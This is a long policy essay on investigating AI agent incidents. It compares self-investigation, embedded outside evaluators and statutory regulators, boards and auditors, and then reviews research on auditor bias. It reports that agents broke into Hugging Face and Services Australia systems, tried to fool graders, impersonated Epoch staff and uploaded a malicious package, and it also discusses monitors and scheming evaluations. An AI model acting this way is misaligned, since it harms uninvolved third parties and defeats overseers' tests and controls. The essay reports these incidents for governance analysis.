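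Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists by forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for inventive ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Other developers could then copy a method and find out whether it works for them. Scientists outside the industry could join the debate about standards, which is hard now because they know so much less than the companies. Readers could also judge the evaluators. If a team publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated well or was merely friendly to the company. Cotra admits that the Hugging Face report fell short of this ideal, since it described its methods but left out the prompts and code.

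Apollo has proposed something closer to an audit. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published five days after Cotra's essay, sets out a design in which evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) followed a day later with four claims that a developer should be able to make about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to defeat its own or its successors' alignment and controls:

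- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and simulated attacks suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
- If the model reasoned about subversion, the developer would detect it.

These claims are much more precise than a general assurance that a model is safe. A single clear transcript of an agent disabling its monitor would refute the third. The claims are harder to confirm, because an evaluator who finds no attempts at subversion can conclude little unless the fourth is also true, and nobody has settled how strong the evaluations in the second must be. Cotra's objection therefore applies mainly to favourable verdicts.

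Incident investigators can establish without an industry standard that an agent stole credentials, or that staff saw an alert and let the run continue, but they need one to judge whether the company had taken adequate precautions. Until there is a standard, the factual part of a report will be more reliable than its judgement of the company, and readers will need the evidence to assess that judgement.

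Some evidence cannot be published, however. Apollo Research has suggested that an outsider could inspect sensitive internal material and report only the conclusion, which would make the developer's claims more credible without revealing its secrets. That may sometimes be the best option, but readers would have to take the conclusion on trust, which Cotra wants to make unnecessary.

### The shortage of qualified people

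An outside investigator of AI incidents must understand how models are trained, be able to run experiments on them, and not be employed by the companies where most people with those skills work. Few organisations qualify. The Anthropic pilot used one evaluator, and the report on the Hugging Face incident had three contributors, who had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

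Much depends on a handful of groups such as METR. Between 22 September and 5 November 2026, METR published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, testimony to the US Senate, reviews of two sections of an Anthropic risk report, and the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring that it ran with Redwood. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluation organisations will have to move staff from research and pre-release testing to embedded work. A large incident would draw more staff away from those tasks.

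Supporters reply that demand will increase the supply of investigators. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, partly to investigate incidents. Standard contracts and shared methods would also reduce the work each assessment takes. But training investigators takes longer than raising money, and the cooling-off periods that protect developers' secrets may deter recruits who hope to work at a developer later. For the next year or two, outsiders will probably be able to investigate only a few serious incidents thoroughly, which is one reason for METR to reserve deep investigations for the worst incidents.

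### Evaluators with something to sell or hide

Some outside investigators have products to sell. Apollo offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, and Transluce offers Docent, software for analysing what agents do. An evaluator that reports weak monitoring at a developer may be right, but its report also points to a need for products like its own.

Some potential investigators run the same kind of tests they would have to investigate. Irregular, which supplied Anthropic's faulty environments, could hardly lead an inquiry into them. Government evaluators have the same problem. Scientific American reported that in the AI Security Institute's own tests, agents took 19 actions outside the intended scope in 10 of 122 runs. In October 2026 the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026)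 recounts that the agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to break into a database and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they twice found their way back to the real one.

The usual remedy is a set of rules about conflicts of interest. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research says it generally asks for payment at market rates but refuses any that depends on the result. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer out of that developer's evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed in September by more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, would go further and bar evaluators that do other significant business with frontier AI companies. It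 also calls for developers to embed several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. If several evaluators were available, a developer could give an incident to a team that had no part in the test, although there will sometimes be too few qualified groups to do this.

### Dependence on the developer's goodwill

An invited investigator can do only what the developer allows. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* names METR and Apollo among the evaluators that lack the time and model access to test rigorously. A developer has the least reason to grant more of either when it expects the findings to be bad.

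A developer's public promises may not settle how much access outside investigators get. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI followed. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months with limited access.

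Supporters can answer that this is still far more than outsiders had a year earlier, and that OpenAI agreed to it voluntarily. A developer that ends an arrangement after a critical report also has to explain why, provided the evaluators are free to speak. Apollo secured the right to publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. The Forum's letter asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

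Other people may also hold part of the evidence. Epoch and Trajectory published their accounts of the October incident on the same day, though no regulator required it. Neely says they were candid because each was certain the other would publish. That pressure works when the victim has noticed the attack and kept logs, but Anthropic's cases show that this doesn't always happen.

A system that relies on developers' goodwill is weakest at covering the whole industry. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers who invite evaluators take on legal and reputational risks that other developers avoid, including the risk that a court will order the release of what the evaluators collect. A voluntary system could therefore penalise the more careful companies and discourage others from joining. Charnock and colleagues still recommend that developers begin inviting evaluators now, but as the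 practice matures, they want evaluators to take particularly serious or unresolved concerns to a government body when a company's own governance has failed to deal with them.

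## The case for investigators and auditors with legal powers

Investigators with legal powers can demand records and question staff whether or not the developer agrees. The main argument for these powers is that AI incidents harm people who never agreed to take the risk. Hugging Face had no part in the evaluation that led OpenAI's agents to break into its systems. Nor did Services Australia, the government agency whose statistics portal OpenAI's agents breached in June 2026. OpenAI learned of that breach in August (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it wrote to a general government inbox. Under a voluntary system, the developer decides what victims are told and when.

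### The limits of asking

After the Hugging Face break-in, members of the US Congress asked OpenAI to release its logs and answer a list of questions, in a letter published by Representative Casar's office. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI answered some of the questions but did not send the logs. A second letter from Casar's office listed what was still missing, including the task prompt, the scoring incentives given to the models, and what became of the credentials and data the models took. Without the prompt and incentives, nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether the task pushed the models towards breaking in or whether they would have done it under ordinary instructions.

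Senators had similar complaints. Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry in September, objected that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In a letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked whether METR and Redwood had received unrestricted access to the relevant logs for the whole period. Congress can compel answers by subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over evidence. But it has no permanent staff of AI investigators, and its attention shifts to other issues.

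A second argument is fairness between developers. Arnold and Llerena, who write for the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that under voluntary reporting, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than companies that keep quiet. A duty that applies to all developers would remove that disadvantage and reach those that would never invite an evaluator in.

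Legal powers can also extend beyond the developer. Evidence about one incident may be spread among a testing partner, a hosting company and the victim, and an invited investigator usually has an agreement with only one of them.

### A regulator that receives reports

In the most familiar design, developers must report incidents to a public authority, which can then demand more information. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers tell governments about incidents, near misses and dangerous abilities. Developers would also share information about risks and safeguards with other developers that contributed their own. Commercially sensitive details of how they build models would go only to governments. Kolt and colleagues argue that a government recipient must be able to keep secrets, understand the technical material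 and act on it impartially. They concede that governments will have to develop this combination of abilities.

Arnold and Llerena also want such an authority to have investigative powers, because officials often cannot know what to ask until something has gone wrong. For the Hugging Face incident, they would ask how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long the breach lasted before OpenAI noticed it, and whether earlier incidents should have served as a warning. They would also give the authority power to revise its reporting rules as it learns which events matter.

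Some proposals combine incident reporting with the power to stop a model. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to report incidents and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to slow or shut down dangerous models (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). This power is useful in an emergency, but engineers may speak less freely to an agency that can close their project.

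### Licensed auditors whom developers must hire

Under the second design, the government licenses private organisations and requires developers to hire one. The leading American version is the FRONTIER Act (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office calls the licensed bodies independent verification organisations.

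The bill would require more of larger developers. Companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual independent audit of whether they follow their own safety rules. Companies above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a verification organisation, which would continuously assess whether their safeguards are good enough and could see unredacted records at any time. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on the model. A developer that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day.

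The bill would give auditors much stronger rights than METR had at OpenAI. But the summary describes ongoing assessment of a developer's safety system and does not assign anyone to reconstruct a particular incident. A verifier already inside the company would be well placed to do that if the rules required it. The verifier would also have to apply a vague standard, because the bill defines adequate protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Cotra's objection that there are no agreed rules to audit against applies fully here.

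AVERI, an institute that promotes independent AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. California has passed two laws on independent auditing, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up independent verification organisations, with requirements for their expertise and independence, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator McNerney's office. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expected the laws to be a first step towards a system with more required audits.

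### A standing accident board

An accident board, like those in aviation, looks for causes and recommends changes but doesn't punish anyone. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed one for AI called the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members for five-year terms with the Senate's approval, and no more than three could belong to one party. The board could subpoena witnesses, employ its own engineers and forensic experts, and study near misses as well as completed attacks, but it would not assign legal fault. In November, a bipartisan group proposed a review board for both cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

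The board in Markey's bill might have no clear authority over the Hugging Face or Services Australia cases. As Johnson describes the bill, the board would examine attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is a private company, and Services Australia belongs to a foreign government. The board could also study near misses and weaknesses in the AI supply chain, so it might be able to examine either case on those grounds.

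The United States has tried something similar for ordinary hacking. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, brought together officials and industry experts but could not compel evidence. In 2024 it reported that hackers linked to China had read American officials' email because of avoidable errors at Microsoft. It also found that Microsoft had published a mistaken account of the cause and corrected it only after the board's repeated questions. This is good evidence that an outside board can improve on a company's own explanation, even without subpoena power. But such a board may not last. The Department of Homeland Security had drafted *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) to put the board into law, but Congress did not pass it, and a new administration dismissed the members in January 2025.

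Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would create another board, but it would set testing and security standards rather than investigate accidents. The bill would also set up a voluntary incident database. Its broad definition of a safety incident covers any event that materially increases the risk of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment. Most of the 2026 incidents would probably fit, but developers could decline to report them.

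The three designs could coexist. A regulator can compel a first report quickly, an auditor can check practices between incidents, and a board can spend months on the worst cases. But one institution would struggle to do all three jobs, because people are less likely to admit mistakes to an investigator who can fine them.

### What the law requires today

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so an equally capable model trained more efficiently could fall outside them. The EU's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them.

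| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Theft of or tampering with model weights, or loss of control, that injures or kills someone; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer by a model | The same categories | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
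| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, including when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Who can follow up | The Office of Emergency Services reviews reports; the attorney general can sue | A new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the law and makes rules; the attorney general can sue | The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and appoint outside experts |
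| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | No general audit duty; the code calls for independent evaluators before release, with exceptions |

The American laws require developers to report little. According to IRMI, a New York report must give a date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Neither state gives its reporting office a team of investigators with a right to enter a developer's premises or run its models. New York's office has more room to expand because developers' fees will fund it, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, and it can write regulations.

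Where these laws mention outside evaluators, they mainly require developers to disclose their involvement. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far third parties were involved. A developer could comply by reporting that it had involved no third parties.

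European officials have the strongest powers on paper. They can request access to a model, and since 2 August 2026 they have been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Their ability to use these powers depends on their staff, and The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* puts the enforcement team at 36 people.

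### Would the 2026 incidents have been reportable?

Arnold and Llerena tested the Hugging Face break-in against the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The break-in caused none of these harms.

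The remaining ground for requiring a report is deception. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour, and only if the deception demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets the first two conditions. The agents bypassed restrictions to cheat on a test, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They find the last condition hardest to satisfy, because stealing test answers is far less serious than causing mass injury. They conclude that OpenAI may have had no duty to report.

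They were writing in July, before OpenAI revealed its agents' attempts to fool automated graders. Those attempts make deception easier to show, but how much catastrophic risk the episode demonstrated is still open to dispute, so a developer's lawyers could still reasonably advise against filing. A report that met only the legal minimum would have given officials less information than OpenAI voluntarily published on 21 July.

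Anthropic's incidents fit the American definition even less well. The Next Web notes that one of its models endangered strangers by uploading a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. But no one was injured, and the models did not need to deceive Anthropic to get online because the test environments were already connected to the internet. The AI Security Institute's tests raise a different problem, because these laws place duties on developers, not on the organisations that test their models.

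The narrowness was partly deliberate. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, changes to SB 53 limited some incident categories to events that actually result in harm. Without that limit, California might have been able to treat the Hugging Face break-in simply as a loss of control. The FRONTIER Act would return to broader categories. Trahan's summary lists loss of control and theft of weights as reportable without mentioning injury.

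The European code seems a better fit because it explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches. But the AI Act regulates models that companies place on the European market, and one of the models behind the Hugging Face incident was an unreleased prototype. It is unclear whether the duty covers an accident during private testing of such a model. The incident also happened a few weeks before the Commission could impose fines.

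Even with a broad definition, the reporting period starts only when the company learns of an incident. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August, so California's 15-day period would have begun about seven months after it happened. A law that requires reporting but not monitoring could reward developers for not looking for incidents, so a complete rule would also need to set a minimum standard of monitoring.

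### The debate in autumn 2026

OpenAI itself asked Congress for federal rules on 9 September, when Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory independent assessment, incident reporting, monitoring for misalignment, and prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls. He also wanted to require companies to pass alignment evaluations before releasing a model. In June, Sam Altman had prepared to lobby against requiring government approval before a model's release, as Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported. The two positions are compatible if companies that pass the required evaluations can release a model without waiting for an official's permission.

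The written-notice rule would clearly have covered the Hugging Face incident, which makes it more useful than the existing state definitions. It might not cover Anthropic's cases, where the intended barrier was missing. That would depend largely on whether Congress counted a misconfigured network as a control that a model had circumvented.

Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill at about the same time. IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, reported that sources described the bill as the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the November midterm elections. Representative Ro Khanna wanted to go further, calling for certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency, Semafor reported. METR testified at a Senate hearing on the subject on 30 September.

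Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. At a House subcommittee hearing on 2 December, members suggested that existing legislation might already provide suitable enforcement tools, White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. Prosecutors can already pursue computer crimes and victims can sue, but those proceedings exist to assign liability, and they start only after someone notices an injury worth pursuing.

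A federal law could also remove duties that states have already imposed. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, independent auditing or incident reporting, and its sponsors aimed this clause at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. Developers would gain a single set of rules, but if Congress later weakened those rules, states could not replace the lost protections with their own.

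In Britain, a parliamentary committee has asked for an unredacted report on the incidents. The Prime Minister's Office said on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement that includes disclosure of incidents and independent checks. The announcement gives British investigators no new powers.

### Objections to legal powers

**Governments lack the expertise.** A regulator would face the same shortage of qualified people as invited investigators, and public salaries make it hard to compete for them. With wide powers but too few specialists, it might collect thousands of documents and understand very little. The size of the European team suggests this worry is realistic.

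Licensing private auditors would partly address the shortage of experts by spreading the cost of recruitment, though it cannot quickly increase the number of experienced people. Fees on developers, as in New York, would help a regulator offer higher pay. Even OpenAI wants the US government to hire more scientists for its testing programme at the Commerce Department. Legal powers can also make up for some gaps in an investigator's knowledge, because engineers can be required to explain their systems.

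**Reports could leak secrets.** A government archive of unpatched vulnerabilities and working attack methods would be valuable to spies and criminals. California tries to manage this by limiting access to reports on the internal use of models to staff with a specific need to know, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact the documents they publish, but its verifiers would see the originals.

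Such precautions also have a drawback. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws prevent officials from passing on what they learn, so a warning about national security might stay in a state agency that cannot act on it. California's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That report will give an early sign of how much the public learns from confidential reporting.

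**The process would be too slow.** The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days to write its main rules, and AI companies release several models in that time. A board with Senate-confirmed members could take even longer to start work. This delay is a good reason to leave containment to the developer, but a weaker reason to oppose legal powers altogether, because a law can require a brief notice within days and a full account later. Evidence has to be preserved immediately, and a rule against deleting relevant logs would protect it before any investigator arrived.

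**Industry would capture the system.** The Next Web points out that OpenAI already follows every federal rule it has proposed, so the rules would burden its smaller competitors more. Fortune (2026) raised a similar concern about security requirements that OpenAI said had caused "great cost and delays". Investigators may also come from the industry they examine. For instance, Warner's risk board would include experts affiliated with AI developers.

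High thresholds reduce the first danger, and the FRONTIER Act would impose continuous verification only on a few very large companies. To address the second danger, capture, Warner's bill would require board members to disclose financial and employment ties and recuse themselves from decisions that would directly benefit them or their employers. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to report each year on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry. These measures would make capture easier to detect but would not prevent it, because verifiers would still want clients and officials might still hope for jobs at developers.

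**Companies would disclose less.** Anthropic and OpenAI published long accounts of their failures in 2026 while facing few legal consequences. If each admission had exposed them to a fine of $1 million a day, their lawyers would have cut much of what they published. The threat of fines could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, which seems to me the most serious of these objections.

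Several proposals try to reduce this risk. Markey's board would find causes without assigning fault. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise some reports, and would set minimum requirements for risk assessments so that a company gained nothing by skipping them. Another federal bill, described in a press release on Capitol Releases, would accept a first report in good faith and let the developer add details later. None of these proposals would protect a company from a lawsuit by the victim. Voluntary disclosure also has limits, as the missing logs and redacted passages show.

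### Where the three views part

Supporters of the three approaches disagree first about whether an investigator's interests change the findings. Supporters of self-investigation think a company can keep bias in check, while supporters of invited outsiders think the main problem is that internal investigators work for the developer. Advocates of legal powers worry that outsiders are also compromised if they need the developer's permission or money.

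They also differ on whether insiders, who know the systems, would find more than outsiders, who can compare companies. A subpoena gives investigators a right to the records, but only well-informed investigators will know which ones to request.

All three approaches depend on AI models to search the transcripts, and those models may not be reliable. If a developer's monitor misses a type of failure, an independent investigator who relies on the same monitor may miss it too.

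The sharpest disagreement is about who chooses the questions, sets the time limit, decides what to redact and publishes the result. The developer has the final say on most of these under the first two approaches, and a legislature or public body does under the third.

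## Whether paying the auditor changes the findings

Nobody has tested whether AI investigators reach more favorable conclusions when the developer chooses or pays them. Researchers have tested this on auditors, who face much the same conflict because the company they check usually hires them. The results suggest that this arrangement biases findings, that some remedies work much better than others, and that the choice of remedy depends on whether anyone can check the auditor's conclusions.

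### Bias without dishonesty

The psychological argument goes back to *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, by Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 1997. The paper argues that bias usually enters while the auditor is weighing the evidence, and that the auditor does not notice it. An honest auditor can then sincerely report a biased conclusion. Ethics training and the threat of punishment ought to help less with this kind of bias than they would if auditors saw the truth and then decided whether to report it, as most people assume they do.

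Their main evidence was a series of experiments about a lawsuit. Participants read depositions, police reports and doctors' reports from a case about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Each participant was assigned to play the plaintiff or the defendant, and pairs tried to negotiate a settlement. If they failed, they paid a substantial penalty, and the award was set by an impartial judge who had already ruled on the same papers. Before negotiating, each participant privately predicted the judge's award. Participants had nothing to gain from a biased prediction, yet plaintiffs predicted much larger awards than defendants did. The gap between a pair's predictions was also a strong indicator of whether they would settle.

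The researchers then tried to remove the bias. Paying people for accurate predictions made no measurable difference, and neither did having them write an essay arguing the other side's case. When the researchers explained the bias and tested people on the explanation, participants concluded that their opponents would be biased but they would not. The one change that helped was telling people which side they were on after they had read the papers. The bias then shrank substantially, and almost every pair settled quickly. Taking a side seems to change how people read evidence, and they cannot easily undo that later.

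An auditor's position makes this worse. Auditors know the managers who would be hurt by a critical report, but not the investors who would be hurt by a falsely favourable one. A critical report may lose them the client immediately, while a lawsuit over a false one may come years later or never. Accounting rules are also often loose enough to justify either report.

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes how small concessions can build up, a process it calls moral seduction. In its example, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass in the first year. In the second year the client goes slightly too far, and objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear breach, and by the fourth, auditor and client are covering up together. An evaluator who spent years embedded at one AI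 developer could drift in the same way.

They also doubt that disclosing a conflict of interest solves the problem. In research they cite, advisers were sometimes more willing to give biased advice when they knew the recipient was aware of the conflict. Recipients had trouble using the warning, because advice influences people even when they know its source is trying to manipulate them. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein urged the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to eliminate the conflicts rather than pursue better training and stronger sanctions.

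### A test on working auditors

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested 139 professionals from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each judged five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

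The difference is statistically significant but modest, and no real client or fee was involved. But these auditors were unusually wary. The consent form they signed mentioned bias in its title, and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after its client Enron, an energy company, collapsed.

In two more experiments, designed to separate the effect of money from that of loyalty, members of the public acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company. A panel of experts had valued the company at $14 million. Each agent first advised the client and then gave the experimenters a private estimate, earning a bonus if it came close to the experts' figure. In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates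 by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

The agents' bias did not differ significantly between those who earned a flat fee, shared in the client's gains or hoped for future business. In the second experiment, it also did not differ significantly between agents who had got to know the client and agents who had never met them. Each experiment had only 56 agents spread over six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. But agents on a flat fee were biased too, so removing the financial incentive did not remove the bias. Refusing a fee, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, may therefore help less than hoped if AI investigators come to think of the developer as their client.

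### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence comes from pollution audits, because researchers could check the auditors' readings by measuring again. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

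For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes.

| Change | How it worked | What the experiment shows about its separate effect |
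|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use it | Nothing, because it always came with central payment |
| Central payment | Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant from a pool raised for the study | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Repeat measurements | Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of readings, typically ten days after the auditor | Tentative signs of an effect |
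| Bonus for accuracy | In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how well readings matched the repeat measurements | Evidence of an effect, but not from random assignment |

Near the end of the experiment, the same colleges re-measured a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulate matter from boilers, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 93% of these plants as within the limit, and 73% as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

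The repeat measurements also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. It is more likely that many auditors made up a safe-looking number without measuring anything than that they only made bad results look better, since that would have given them no reason to hide good ones. Audit prices support this explanation. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one would cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study.

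The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, where the repeat measurements found 14%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. The improvement therefore came from changing the terms of the firms' work, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

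Plants in the new system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. The drop was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The study's tentative estimates are $1,300 per plant for the cost of the reform and $7,300 for the benefit.

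#### Which change made the difference

The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, so the experiment cannot show the effect of payment alone. For example, it cannot show what would happen if plants still chose their auditors but a central fund paid the auditors.

The bonus seems to have made auditors more truthful, although something else might have changed when it began. During the first year, auditors reported falling pollution at plants in the new system, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the bonus began, reported pollution at these plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with no similar jump at plants under the old system. The evidence on repeat measurements is weaker. Audit firms became more accurate at plants under the old system after one of their clients there was unexpectedly re-measured, presumably because they realised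 that someone might check.

Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depend on one another. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor on higher pay can keep the money or share it with the plant. If the plant still chooses the auditor, the auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when someone checks a few readings. They also warn that two years is a short time, and that the engineers who repeat the measurements might eventually collude with auditors.

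Auditors in Gujarat responded to checks and a bonus, while participants in the lawsuit experiment did not respond to payment for accuracy, probably because the two groups were failing in different ways. An auditor who writes down a reading without taking a sample knows the reading is made up and can stop when someone begins to check, whereas a person who sincerely misreads a lawsuit is unaware of the error. Incentives for accuracy seem to work against fabrication, at least when someone can establish the right answer, and much less well against biased judgement.

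### Consulting fees

Research on financial audits is less conclusive, because nobody can re-measure a company's profits the way engineers can re-measure its smoke. Many studies examine whether auditors are more lenient towards clients that also buy consulting or tax advice from them. Moore and colleagues report that by 1999, services other than auditing brought the major accounting firms 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits.

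Some studies found the expected bias. In 2002 Frankel, Johnson and Nelson reported that companies paying their auditors more for services other than auditing showed more signs of earnings management, which means using the flexibility in accounting rules to report the profits they want. A year later, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew concluded that the result depended on how researchers measured earnings management.

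Studies have tended to find no link between auditors' fees and their opinions. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors of companies in financial distress were no less likely to warn that the company might fail when they earned large fees from it for services other than the audit. In Australia, Craswell, Stokes and Laughton found that auditors who depended more on a client's fees were just as willing to qualify their opinion of its accounts.

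Doing other work for a company may even improve the audit, because a firm that handles the company's taxes learns things that could help it spot errors in the accounts. The best-known evidence is from Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), who studied companies that had to correct their published accounts. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor made fewer such corrections. Fees for designing financial systems or for internal audit had no significant link with corrections, while fees for some unspecified services were linked to more of them. Moore and colleagues list this study among those suggesting that fees bias auditors, but the tax result suggests otherwise. The tax result could also arise because careful companies buy more tax advice.

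None of these researchers could assign fees at random, and their measures of a bad audit are crude. Their results give fair reason to doubt that consulting fees corrupt most audits, but little reason to think that payment is harmless, because every auditor in these studies depended on the client for the audit fee, whether or not it also did consulting work. None of the studies compared auditors whom the client chose and paid with auditors whom it neither chose nor paid, as Duflo and colleagues did.

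### Sarbanes-Oxley, inspection and rotation

American lawmakers acted before researchers had settled the question. In 2000 the SEC proposed to stop auditors from selling several other services to the companies they audit. The accounting firms lobbied heavily against the proposal, and the SEC instead required companies to disclose the fees. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after scandals at Enron, which Arthur Andersen had both audited and advised, and at the telecoms company WorldCom.

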